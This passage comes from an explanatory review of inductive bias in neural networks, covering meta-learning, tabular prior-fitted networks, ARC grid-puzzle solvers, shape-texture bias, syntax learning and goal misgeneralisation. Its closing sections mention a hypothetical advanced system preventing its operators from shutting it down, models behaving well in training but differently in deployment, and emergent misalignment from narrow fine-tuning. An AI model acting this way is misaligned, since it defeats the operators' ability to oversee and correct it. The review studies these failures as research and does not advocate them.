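The network could handle unfamiliar rules if they recombined familiar components. It was right 95% of the time on new pairings of input and output patterns that had each occurred in meta-training, but usually wrong when a rule put its function word in a new place or took three inputs instead of two. Willkomm and colleagues infer that the network substitutes new words into patterns it has practised. This explains their results well but does not refute the comparison with people, since nobody has tested people on the same questions.

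### How far starting weights can replace architecture

Bencomo and colleagues asked whether meta-learning could give very different architectures the same bias. They used Meta-SGD to meta-train 430 models of four types (plain networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers), with one adaptation step per task. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random starting weights for up to 200 ordinary steps.

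In the first experiment, the networks learned concepts such as "red and large" from a few labelled objects. The 16 possible objects differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and the networks received them either as images or as strings of four bits. With five labelled objects, ordinary training gave accuracies from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and input format. Meta-learning raised all of them and narrowed the range to 82.3–85.8%. With ordinary training, the plain network did better with bits (67.1%) than with images (63.5%), but with meta-learning it did almost equally well with both (82.9% and 82.3%).

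In the second experiment, the networks had to tell apart 20 new handwritten characters from Omniglot after seeing five examples of each. Random guessing would give 5% accuracy. The last three columns of the table show the networks' accuracy after meta-training on different sets of alphabets.

| Network | 200 ordinary steps | All 30 alphabets | 5 European | 12 ancient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.736 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.898 |
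| Transformer | 0.119 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.554 |
| Plain | 0.285 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.601 |
| LSTM | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.107 |

Meta-learning cut the transformer's gap to the convolutional network from 62 percentage points to five. But the architecture still matters a good deal for the number of errors. After meta-learning, the transformer made twice as many errors as the convolutional network. The plain network made nearly five times as many, up from 2.7 times with ordinary training.

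The convolutional network also depended least on the choice of alphabets. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, its accuracy fell by five points, while the transformer's fell by 34, to below that of the plain network. The convolutional network's spatial assumptions hold for any alphabet, whereas the transformer had to learn its bias from the alphabets it was given. The European column warrants some caution, because two of the networks scored exactly the same with five alphabets as with all 30, which is odd.

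In the third experiment, the networks had to learn a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 7, from noisy examples between 0 and 99. After meta-training on odd divisors up to 40, their mean squared errors on even divisors were between 0.8 and 2.5, far lower than without meta-learning. But after meta-training on divisors from 1 to 20, every network failed on divisors from 21 to 40, with errors above 50, compared with about 80 for always guessing the average remainder.

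In this case meta-learning did harm, as networks with random starting weights had lower errors after ten ordinary steps than meta-trained networks in every combination of architecture, input format and number of examples. The LSTM with bit strings was the best meta-trained network on familiar divisors but the worst on larger ones, with errors of about 100. Bencomo and colleagues plotted the predictions of an LSTM that received images, and the curves resembled those for the small divisors used in meta-training, even though the examples clearly showed a different function.

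Starting weights can therefore replace much of the bias from architecture and input format, as long as new tasks resemble those in meta-training. On tasks unlike those, a built-in assumption helps if it still holds, as it did for the convolutional network on new alphabets. None of the four architectures has a built-in preference for functions that repeat at regular intervals, which may be why they all failed on larger divisors.

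### Priors written as data generators

If meta-learning works only on tasks like those in meta-training, one response is to generate a very wide range of tasks. Prior-fitted networks do this for tabular data, such as medical records with one row per patient. The designer writes a program that generates random artificial datasets, and this program is the prior. During training, a transformer receives a dataset with some answers hidden and learns to predict them. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, this objective pushes the network's predictions towards those of exact Bayesian inference under the designer's prior.

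For example, suppose the generator picks half its functions from all 256 on three-bit strings and half from the 16 that depend only on the number of ones. The network then receives the answers no for 000 and 001 and yes for 011 and 111. A function from either set gives these answers with probability 1/16, so the two sets remain equally likely. For 010, functions in the second set must answer no, while those in the first are evenly split. A well-trained network would therefore give no a probability of about 75%, which is the correct value.

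The best-known network of this type is TabPFN. Its generator builds random causal models, in which formulas compute some variables from others, and records the variables' values as the columns of a table. On real data, the network takes the whole training table as input and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) reports that this takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees. These add up the predictions of many small decision trees and were long the standard method for tables.

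The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while the current version can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, a variant that uses extra computation for each prediction beat the best method without such pretraining in 96% of comparisons and the best rival pretrained network in 57%.

TabPFN-3.5 is weaker when the test rows differ systematically from the training rows. It ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark with harder tables, but carefully tuned plain networks do better on large tables, on dates later than those in training, and on new groups, such as patients from another hospital. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best alternatives for later dates and new groups. Above about 128,000 rows, its computation grows with the square of the number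 of rows.

Prior Labs sells access to the model, so outside tests are useful. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Networks of this kind did best as a group, but tree-based models and tuned plain networks were highly competitive and often won when computing time was limited. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, scored slightly higher than XGBoost on small medical datasets but lower on two collections of hospital records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

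Designers can respond to such weaknesses by changing the generator. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added more realistic artificial tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The new version did better on real tables of this kind, but the added tables may not explain all of the improvement. Prior Labs also made the network larger and changed its input format by adding Fourier features of each value and the value's rank within its column. Amazon's competing model ranked first among single models on TabArena in November 2026, and Kong (2026), in *Mitra-v2*, attributes its performance to a broader mix of synthetic data.

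## Grid puzzles as a test of all three kinds of bias

Researchers have varied the input format, the built-in symmetries and the additional data on a single benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver receives usually two to four example pairs and must apply the rule to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 squares in ten colours. An answer counts only if every square is right, and solvers normally get two attempts.

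The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, also keeps a semi-private set offline to check results. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model explores and acts in unfamiliar interactive environments.

General-purpose models have nearly solved all three versions. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists scores of 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% for GPT-6.2, and 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on the third version can depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

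Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles and variations of them score far lower, but they are better for studying inductive bias because researchers know everything the networks trained on and can change one source of bias at a time.

### What makes a puzzle solvable from three examples

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle whose output contains a grey diagonal line. The line runs from top left to bottom right if the input has two colours, and from top right to bottom left if it has three. Suppose the grids are 3 × 3 and there are three worked pairs, two with two-colour inputs and one with a three-colour input. About 2.2 million possible inputs have two or three colours, so a learner that treats them all as unrelated learns almost nothing from these pairs about a new input.

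If the solver assumes that swapping the input's colours for others leaves the answer unchanged, the 2.2 million inputs reduce to 3,280 patterns, but the examples cover only three of them. If it assumes that only the number of colours matters, two cases remain, and the examples cover both. The examples may also fit other rules. For instance, if only the three-colour grid contains red, the direction of the line could depend on whether red is present. The solver therefore needs a prior reason to prefer counting colours.

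Spatial symmetry requires more care. Mirroring an input does not change its number of colours, so the line should stay where it is. A network with built-in mirror symmetry for single grids would flip the line and get the answer wrong. But mirroring every grid in the puzzle, including the outputs, gives another valid puzzle with a mirrored rule. Researchers therefore usually transform whole puzzles and treat each transformed copy as a separate task.

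### Telling the network that the grid is two-dimensional

Li and colleagues tested whether a vision transformer can learn such rules when it has plenty of examples. They used RE-ARC, a program that generates new examples of the 400 training puzzles. For each puzzle, they trained a small transformer on a million examples and tested it on 1,000 others. A standard transformer with one token per square solved only 18% of the test cases and did very badly on about 90% of the puzzles.

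This network received the squares as one long row, with filler tokens at the end. The first square of the second row was therefore token 4 in a grid three squares wide, but token 6 in a grid five squares wide. Many of the network's wrong answers were grids of the wrong size. The team then padded every grid to the same width and height, added tokens to mark its edges and the ends of rows, and encoded each token's row and column. The resulting network, ViTARC, solved 66% of the test cases. Removing the edge and row markers lowered the score by 4.6 percentage points in a test on 100 puzzles, so most of the gain came from the other changes. All versions used one token per square, so the experiment does not measure the effect of pixel-level tokens.

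The final version reached 75%. It could learn how much weight to give position relative to colour, and its attention accounted for the two-dimensional distance between squares. It also received object labels: a standard image-processing program found the outlines of objects, and each square's position code included its object's number. In the test on 100 puzzles, relative distance helped most and object labels least. Without relative distance, the network did worse than the simpler version, because the object labels were not always reliable and left less room in the code for rows and columns.

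A million examples were therefore not enough to make up for a poor format, at least for these networks, which had only three layers and saw each example once. Most were no longer improving noticeably by the end of training, but a larger network might still learn the layout.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats the puzzles as images and tackles the original task of solving new puzzles from a few example pairs. Its network, VARC, is a vision transformer with 18 million weights. It enlarges each grid by a random whole-number factor, places it at a random position on a 64 × 64 canvas, and cuts the canvas into 2 × 2 patches. Because a patch can cover several grid squares, it can hold thousands of colour combinations instead of just one of ten colours, which makes memorising harder.

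On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, a version without these features scored 26.8%. Two-dimensional position codes raised this to 43.0%, and the larger patches, with one-pixel shifts, raised it to 45.4%. Placing the grid anywhere on the canvas then gave 48.3%, and random enlargement gave 54.5%. The last two steps are data augmentation, which the canvas makes possible, so the gain is not due to format alone. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the team added the features. Replacing the two-dimensional relative position codes in the finished network with one-dimensional ones lowered the score by only 3.5 points.

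A convolutional network of about the same size scored 47.5%. Its stronger built-in locality gave it no advantage over the transformer.

### Built-in symmetry and the shortest description

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) relied almost entirely on built-in assumptions. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights and trains from scratch on the single puzzle it has to solve. The network is equivariant under reordering the examples, permuting the colours, and rotating or flipping the grids. Liao and Gu designed some layers to break part of the spatial symmetry, which gives the network particular geometric abilities.

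CompressARC's training objective comes from the idea that a short description of a puzzle captures its rule. Imagine the shortest program that prints all the puzzle's grids, with any answer it likes in the missing one. Following the same rule everywhere usually takes less code than making an exception, so the program is likely to print the right answer. Searching through all programs is not feasible. Liao and Gu instead use a network that turns an array of random numbers, z, into the grids, and minimise

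L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy.

The first term is the approximate number of bits needed to specify z. By default, each number in z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, I), which takes no bits. Training can shift and narrow these curves by changing the means μ and variances Σ. Setting one number to 2 ± 0.1, for example, takes about 5.5 bits.

The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's guesses on the known grids. A square takes 3.3 bits if the network gives the correct colour a probability of 10%, but only about 0.015 bits at 99%. The missing grid adds no bits, so the network fills it in using what it has learned from the others. Liao and Gu give the second term extra weight, so the total is not an exact length.

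The loss counts the information in z but not in the network's weights, and the built-in symmetry makes it harder for the network to memorise the puzzle in those weights. In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and a box's colour depends on its direction from the centre, such as red for up and blue for down. A network that treats all colours alike cannot store "up means red" in its weights, so it has to put this information in z, where it adds to the loss. After training, 14 of the 18 arrays that make up z held no information. The information in the other four included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions.

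CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each evaluation puzzle took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. An ordinary convolutional network that also trained on only the target puzzle solved 0.75%.

The gap shows that built-in assumptions can help a great deal, but not how much of that help comes from symmetry, because CompressARC also has a different objective and many hand-designed operations. The network never trained on the training puzzles, but Liao and Gu used them to decide which operations to include, which may partly explain its higher score on that set.

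### Other puzzles and test-time training

The other networks learn from many puzzles. VARC first trains on the 400 training puzzles and about 400,000 extra pairs from RE-ARC. It then trains further on the worked pairs of the puzzle it has to solve, a step called test-time training. To get more out of these few pairs, it also trains on 50 rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of the puzzle. Finally, it answers many transformed versions of the test grid, reverses the transformations and takes a vote.

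Test-time training also helps pretrained language models. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that transforming the puzzles and voting on the answers raised accuracy by up to 260%, and that fine-tuning on each test puzzle raised it by up to a further 300%. These are relative gains from a low starting point. The full method scored 58% on ARC's private test set.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights, combines the two training stages. Its fast and slow modules repeatedly refine an answer. Its training set includes the worked pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not their test answers. When HRM answers, it receives only the test grid and a label for the puzzle, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to which label. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training set.

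ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts of this design matter. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM, so the two modules add little. Repeated refinement mattered much more, mainly during training. Networks trained with it did over 15 points better even when they answered in a single pass. HRM also kept most of its accuracy when trained without the 560 puzzles from outside the evaluation set. It normally trains on 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle, but 300 worked almost as well, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

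*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. With 7 million weights, it scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for HRM. Replacing attention with fixed learned weights between positions lowered TRM's ARC score to 29.6%, but raised its score on hard Sudoku puzzles from 74.7% to 87.4%. A Sudoku grid has 81 squares, so a table of weights for every pair has 6,561 entries. A 30 × 30 ARC grid needs 810,000, which Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks is probably too many for so little data.

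Most of TRM's other ablations used only Sudoku. In one, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when the network kept a single internal state instead of separate ones for its answer and its working. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) found that one state is enough if parts of it change slowly and the network reads its answer only from those parts. This version beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

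Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) studied a released copy of TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. The model solved no puzzles when they replaced the labels with blank or random ones, as expected, because the label is the network's only information about the rule. It reached most of its final accuracy after the first round of refinement (38.3%, against 40.5% at the end), although training with several rounds may have improved that first answer.

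The table puts the main ablations side by side. All the scores are for ARC-AGI-1.

| Network | What was added or changed | Before | After | Test puzzles | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTARC | Two-dimensional layout and positions | 18% | 66% | New examples of training puzzles | 1 |
| ViTARC | Relative distance, position weighting, object labels | 66% | 75% | New examples of training puzzles | 1 |
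| VARC | Two-dimensional positions and canvas | 26.8% | 54.5% | Public evaluation | 2 |
| VARC | Training on other puzzles | 26.4% | 54.5% | Public evaluation | 2 |
| CompressARC | Replaces an ordinary convolutional network | 0.75% | 20% | Public evaluation | 2 |
| HRM | Repeated refinement | 19% | 39% | Public evaluation | 2 |
| HRM | 560 puzzles from outside the evaluation set | 31% | 41% | Public evaluation | 2 |
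| TRM | Attention instead of fixed weights | 29.6% | 44.6% | Public evaluation | 2 |
| TRM | Voting over 1,000 transformed copies | 29.3% | 40.0% | Public evaluation | 1 |

### Which scores can be compared

ViTARC's 75% cannot be compared with the other scores, because each of its networks learned one known rule from a million examples. Scores on different test sets cannot be compared with each other either. HRM solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles but 32% of the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize notes that nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5% on the public set and 2% on the semi-private one. The number of attempts also affects the score, since a second attempt raised VARC's from 49.8% to 54.5%.

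Even VARC's lead over TRM, 54.5% against 44.6% on the same puzzles with two attempts each, is weak evidence about their architectures, because VARC had the generated examples and TRM trained on all the evaluation puzzles together. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) removed both differences by using no generated examples and training on each test puzzle separately. They also matched the number of transformed copies and the number of times they showed the networks an example. The table gives scores on the public evaluation set with two attempts and the larger of their two budgets for test-time training.

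| Training | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Test puzzle only, 51 versions | 34.4% | 10.4% |
| Test puzzle only, 1,001 versions | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Best result with other puzzles first | 40.0% | 37.5% |

VARC's lead over TRM shrinks from 15.9 points to 2.5 when both networks can learn from other puzzles. These raise VARC's best score by 4.5 points and TRM's by 18. TRM may gain more because VARC's image format already supplies some of what TRM has to learn from data. But VARC also has more than twice as many weights, and each figure comes from a single run, so Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck do not rank the architectures.

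The apparent benefit of training on other puzzles also depends on the amount of test-time training. Hu and colleagues had reported 26.4% for VARC without training on other puzzles, and the new study got 26.1% with a similar amount of test-time training. Showing the network about 20 times as many examples of the test puzzle raised this to 34.4%, so part of the apparent benefit of other puzzles had come from stopping test-time training early. The longer training takes 191 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for all 400 puzzles, compared with 12 hours for the shorter training.

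These results are roughly comparable with CompressARC's, because it also trains on one puzzle at a time. VARC scored 35.5% and CompressARC 20%, although VARC had to learn the colour and rotation symmetries from transformed copies. Learning from a single puzzle therefore does not require exact built-in symmetry. The comparison does not show which way of supplying the symmetry is better, because VARC also has over 200 times as many weights and a different input format. ARC Prize predicted that HRM would do about as well as CompressARC if it trained on each test puzzle separately. Nobody has reported that experiment for HRM, but TRM, its simpler successor, scored 19.6% when trained this way.

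## Which solution a network picks when the training data allow several

The example pairs in a grid puzzle often fit more than one rule, so the solver needs a bias towards the intended one. Researchers can use the same kind of ambiguity to measure a network's bias. They train the network on examples where two rules give the same answer until it makes almost no errors, then test it on cases where the rules disagree. Since both rules fit the training examples equally well, the network's test answers show which one it is biased towards.

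In the three-bit example, majority rule and the rule that copies the middle bit both fit the four training strings but disagree on 010 and 101. Each rule gives one yes and one no on those two strings, so a network that gives the same answer for both has learned some third rule. Researchers therefore check that the answers match one of the two rules. To find what leads a network to one rule over the other, they change one thing, such as the architecture, and repeat the test. They also repeat it with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples, because two runs can fit the training data equally well with different rules.

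Training data can also allow several solutions by accident. For example, a network trained only on sums of short numbers can fit them perfectly with a rule that ignores any digits beyond that length.

### Shape and texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the animal's shape and its fur point to the right label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They measured shape bias as

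shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

leaving out answers that matched neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the object's overall shape but made its texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Changing the training data raised its shape bias by 59 percentage points, more than twice the spread between the four architectures.

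A further test suggests that the original networks relied on texture because they could classify much of ImageNet from small patches, without learning whole shapes. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs, the figure was only 10.0%.

Training on the repainted pictures alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy slightly above the original figure, to 76.7%, and improved the network's score at locating objects from 70.7 to 75.1.

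Some later models prefer shape without training on repainted pictures. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for its largest network. That network differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so the figure does not show which of these matters. Pretraining on captioned images has a smaller effect. According to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), it raised shape bias by 7% in one architecture and 12% in another.

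Input format also affects shape bias, but a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognises more shapes. *FlexiViT* (2022) found that vision transformers with larger patches had a higher shape bias mainly because they recognised fewer textures.

Geirhos and colleagues' figures for the original networks come from one pretrained network per architecture. All four preferred texture, and three others gave similar results, but these results do not measure how much the preference varies between random seeds.

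### Whether the networks really depend on texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the mixed images covers the background as well as the object, and includes colours and pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

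Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape.

However, the shuffling was stronger than the smoothing. By the researchers' own measurements, the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, while similar smoothing left about half of the texture. Comparing networks with people is safer because both saw the same images. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images, and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%. Better training therefore closed most of the gap without a change of architecture.

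In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object to the ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Their new test uses clearer images and accounts for how highly the network ranks the right label among all possible ones. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new test, where 0.5 means no preference. Large pretrained models preferred shape.

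These results contradict the original finding less than they seem to, because the new test shows shape and texture in separate images and so measures how well a network can use each cue alone. A network could recognise both equally well and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

### Sentence structure and word order

English speakers turn "The dogs that don't bark do sleep" into a question by moving "do", the auxiliary of the main verb, to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary and produce "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?" Both rules work for "The dogs do chase the cat that doesn't run", where the main auxiliary comes first.

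In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to form questions, using only examples for which the two rules agree. The networks also learned to copy statements, including sentences like the one about the dogs that don't bark, so they had already seen such sentences before the test. A similar experiment on verb tense tested whether networks made the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun.

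The table shows how often networks followed sentence structure in the test cases. Each figure is the median of 100 runs. The sequential network reads word by word, while the tree-structured one combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences.

| Network | Information about sentence structure | Questions | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | None | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential | Brackets around phrases in the text | 35% | 0% |
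| Tree-structured | Wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured | Correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Including the structure in the input format helped a little on one task and not at all on the other. Building a tree into the architecture worked, but only when the tree was correct for each sentence. The tree was a soft constraint, because the tree-structured network could also learn the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training examples required it.

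Details with no obvious link to grammar also mattered. Among the other sequential networks, the median for questions ranged from 1% to 78%, depending on the type of recurrent layer and attention. But none of these networks followed sentence structure on verb tense, so none had a general preference for structure.

Later work shows that transformers can come to prefer rules based on sentence structure without having such structure built into their architecture, which McCoy and colleagues had concluded might be necessary. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every token from the ones before it, consistently led to such rules.

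Another objective trained the same kind of transformer but counted errors only on the output. For a statement and question totalling 21 tokens, language modelling trains on all 21, while this objective trains only on the question. Language modelling's extra training signal comes from predicting the statement, which may push the network to learn how sentences are built.

Ahuja and colleagues also offer an explanation based on simplicity. They scored grammars built from phrases and grammars that follow word order on how simple they were and how well they fitted the training sentences. Transformers tended to follow sentence structure when the phrase-based grammar scored higher, but not in one case where the word-order grammar scored higher.

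Pretraining on ordinary text also biases networks towards sentence structure, as Mueller and colleagues reported in 2022. Ahuja and colleagues therefore trained all their networks from scratch.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Which rule a network learns can depend on chance. In one of McCoy and colleagues' sequential designs, the share of answers that followed sentence structure ranged from 17% to 90% across runs that differed only in the random seed.

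Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of this variation to the statements the network copies. They trained transformers with 50 seeds on the same ambiguous questions and changed only the copying task. When no copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in "The dogs that don't bark do sleep", none of the 50 networks learned the rule based on structure. When every copied statement had one, most networks learned the rule. These statements don't directly show how to form a question, but they separate the subject from its verb, so neighbouring words are no longer enough to predict which verb form comes next.

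When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, networks with different seeds learned different rules. Some runs settled at 100% on the test cases and others at 0%, while the rest kept switching between the rules during training. Every run was perfect on new sentences of the kinds used in training, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies the same split with 80 seeds per setting.

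Averages can hide such a split. If half of the networks score 100% and half score 0%, the mean is 50%, a score that none of them got. A single network may also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads from a trained network and found one part that followed sentence structure and another that followed word order.

### A coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled answers, and an ambiguous training set can leave its goal undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, but it lay at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

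When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from the end of the level to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills, but not its goal, carried over to the new levels. The behaviour was consistent across seeds.

The agent may reach the coin by accident on its way elsewhere, so how often it gets the coin is a poor measure of its goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a simple baseline agent got it in 55.5%.

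"Go to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned, because the two parts of its network learned different substitutes for the coin. One part chooses moves and the other estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall.

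Another of their experiments resembles the test of shape against texture. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it preferred the object with the same colour as the original goal to the one with the same shape.

### How many training levels must separate the goals

A little variety in the training levels can change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of levels, the agent was much more likely to go to the coin wherever it was. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level also learned to find coins anywhere else in it.

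The share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one depends on the game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested three simple maze games, including one in which a mouse must find cheese that usually lies in a corner. In two games, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

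Training may not teach the intended goal if only a very small share of levels separate it from another goal. Suppose the reward in each level is at most 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the other goal then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce an agent with either goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore changed how training selects its levels. Their methods favour levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's own. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels come up more often. In the cheese game, all versions of this method led to the right goal when the goals called for different behaviour in 1% of the original levels. The strongest version worked in all three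 games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

That version needs a program that calculates the best possible reward for each level, which is rarely available for real tasks. With a cruder estimate, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. All the methods also need the right reward in the rare levels and a way to find or create such levels.

### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

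These experiments matter for AI safety because they show that an agent can be trained on a correct reward, behave well in training and still not learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to bring about outcomes much worse than accidents. Their example is a highly advanced system that prevents its operators from shutting it down.

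Experiments in small video games show that an agent can earn full reward in training without learning to pursue what the reward was meant to encourage. They are not evidence that advanced systems will do the same. Testing for a wrong goal is harder outside a game, because developers can check only the differences from training that they have thought of.

### What language models learn from narrow fine-tuning

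Fine-tuning a language model creates the same ambiguity. If every example contains unsafe advice on one subject, the model can fit the examples by learning to give unsafe advice on that subject alone or on any subject. Models often learn the broader behaviour to some degree, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when fine-tuning could change all the weights, behaviour outside the training subject rose in a straight line with behaviour on the subject, with both measured on a probit scale. This scale converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 2.3% becomes −2, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The line explained 97% of the variation across models and training settings. Changing the settings or adding a regulariser therefore generally could not reduce behaviour outside the subject without also reducing what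 the model learned about the subject itself.

Restricting which layers could change did affect the slope of the line, which was 0.63 when fine-tuning changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. For example, if the trained behaviour rose from 50% to 84% of answers on its own subject and started at 2.3% on other subjects, it would rise on those other subjects to about 8.5% with the first slope and 5.2% with the second. In some cases, fine-tuning the last layers taught the behaviour without unsafe effects on other subjects.

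The pattern held across several model families, a broader check than repeating one run with new seeds, but this does not show how much results would vary between seeds. The pattern may also not last as models improve. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) argues that more capable models will more easily distinguish training tasks from real use, which could make their generalisation harder to control. A model that can make this distinction could behave well on the training tasks and differently elsewhere, and that solution would fit the training data as well as the intended one.
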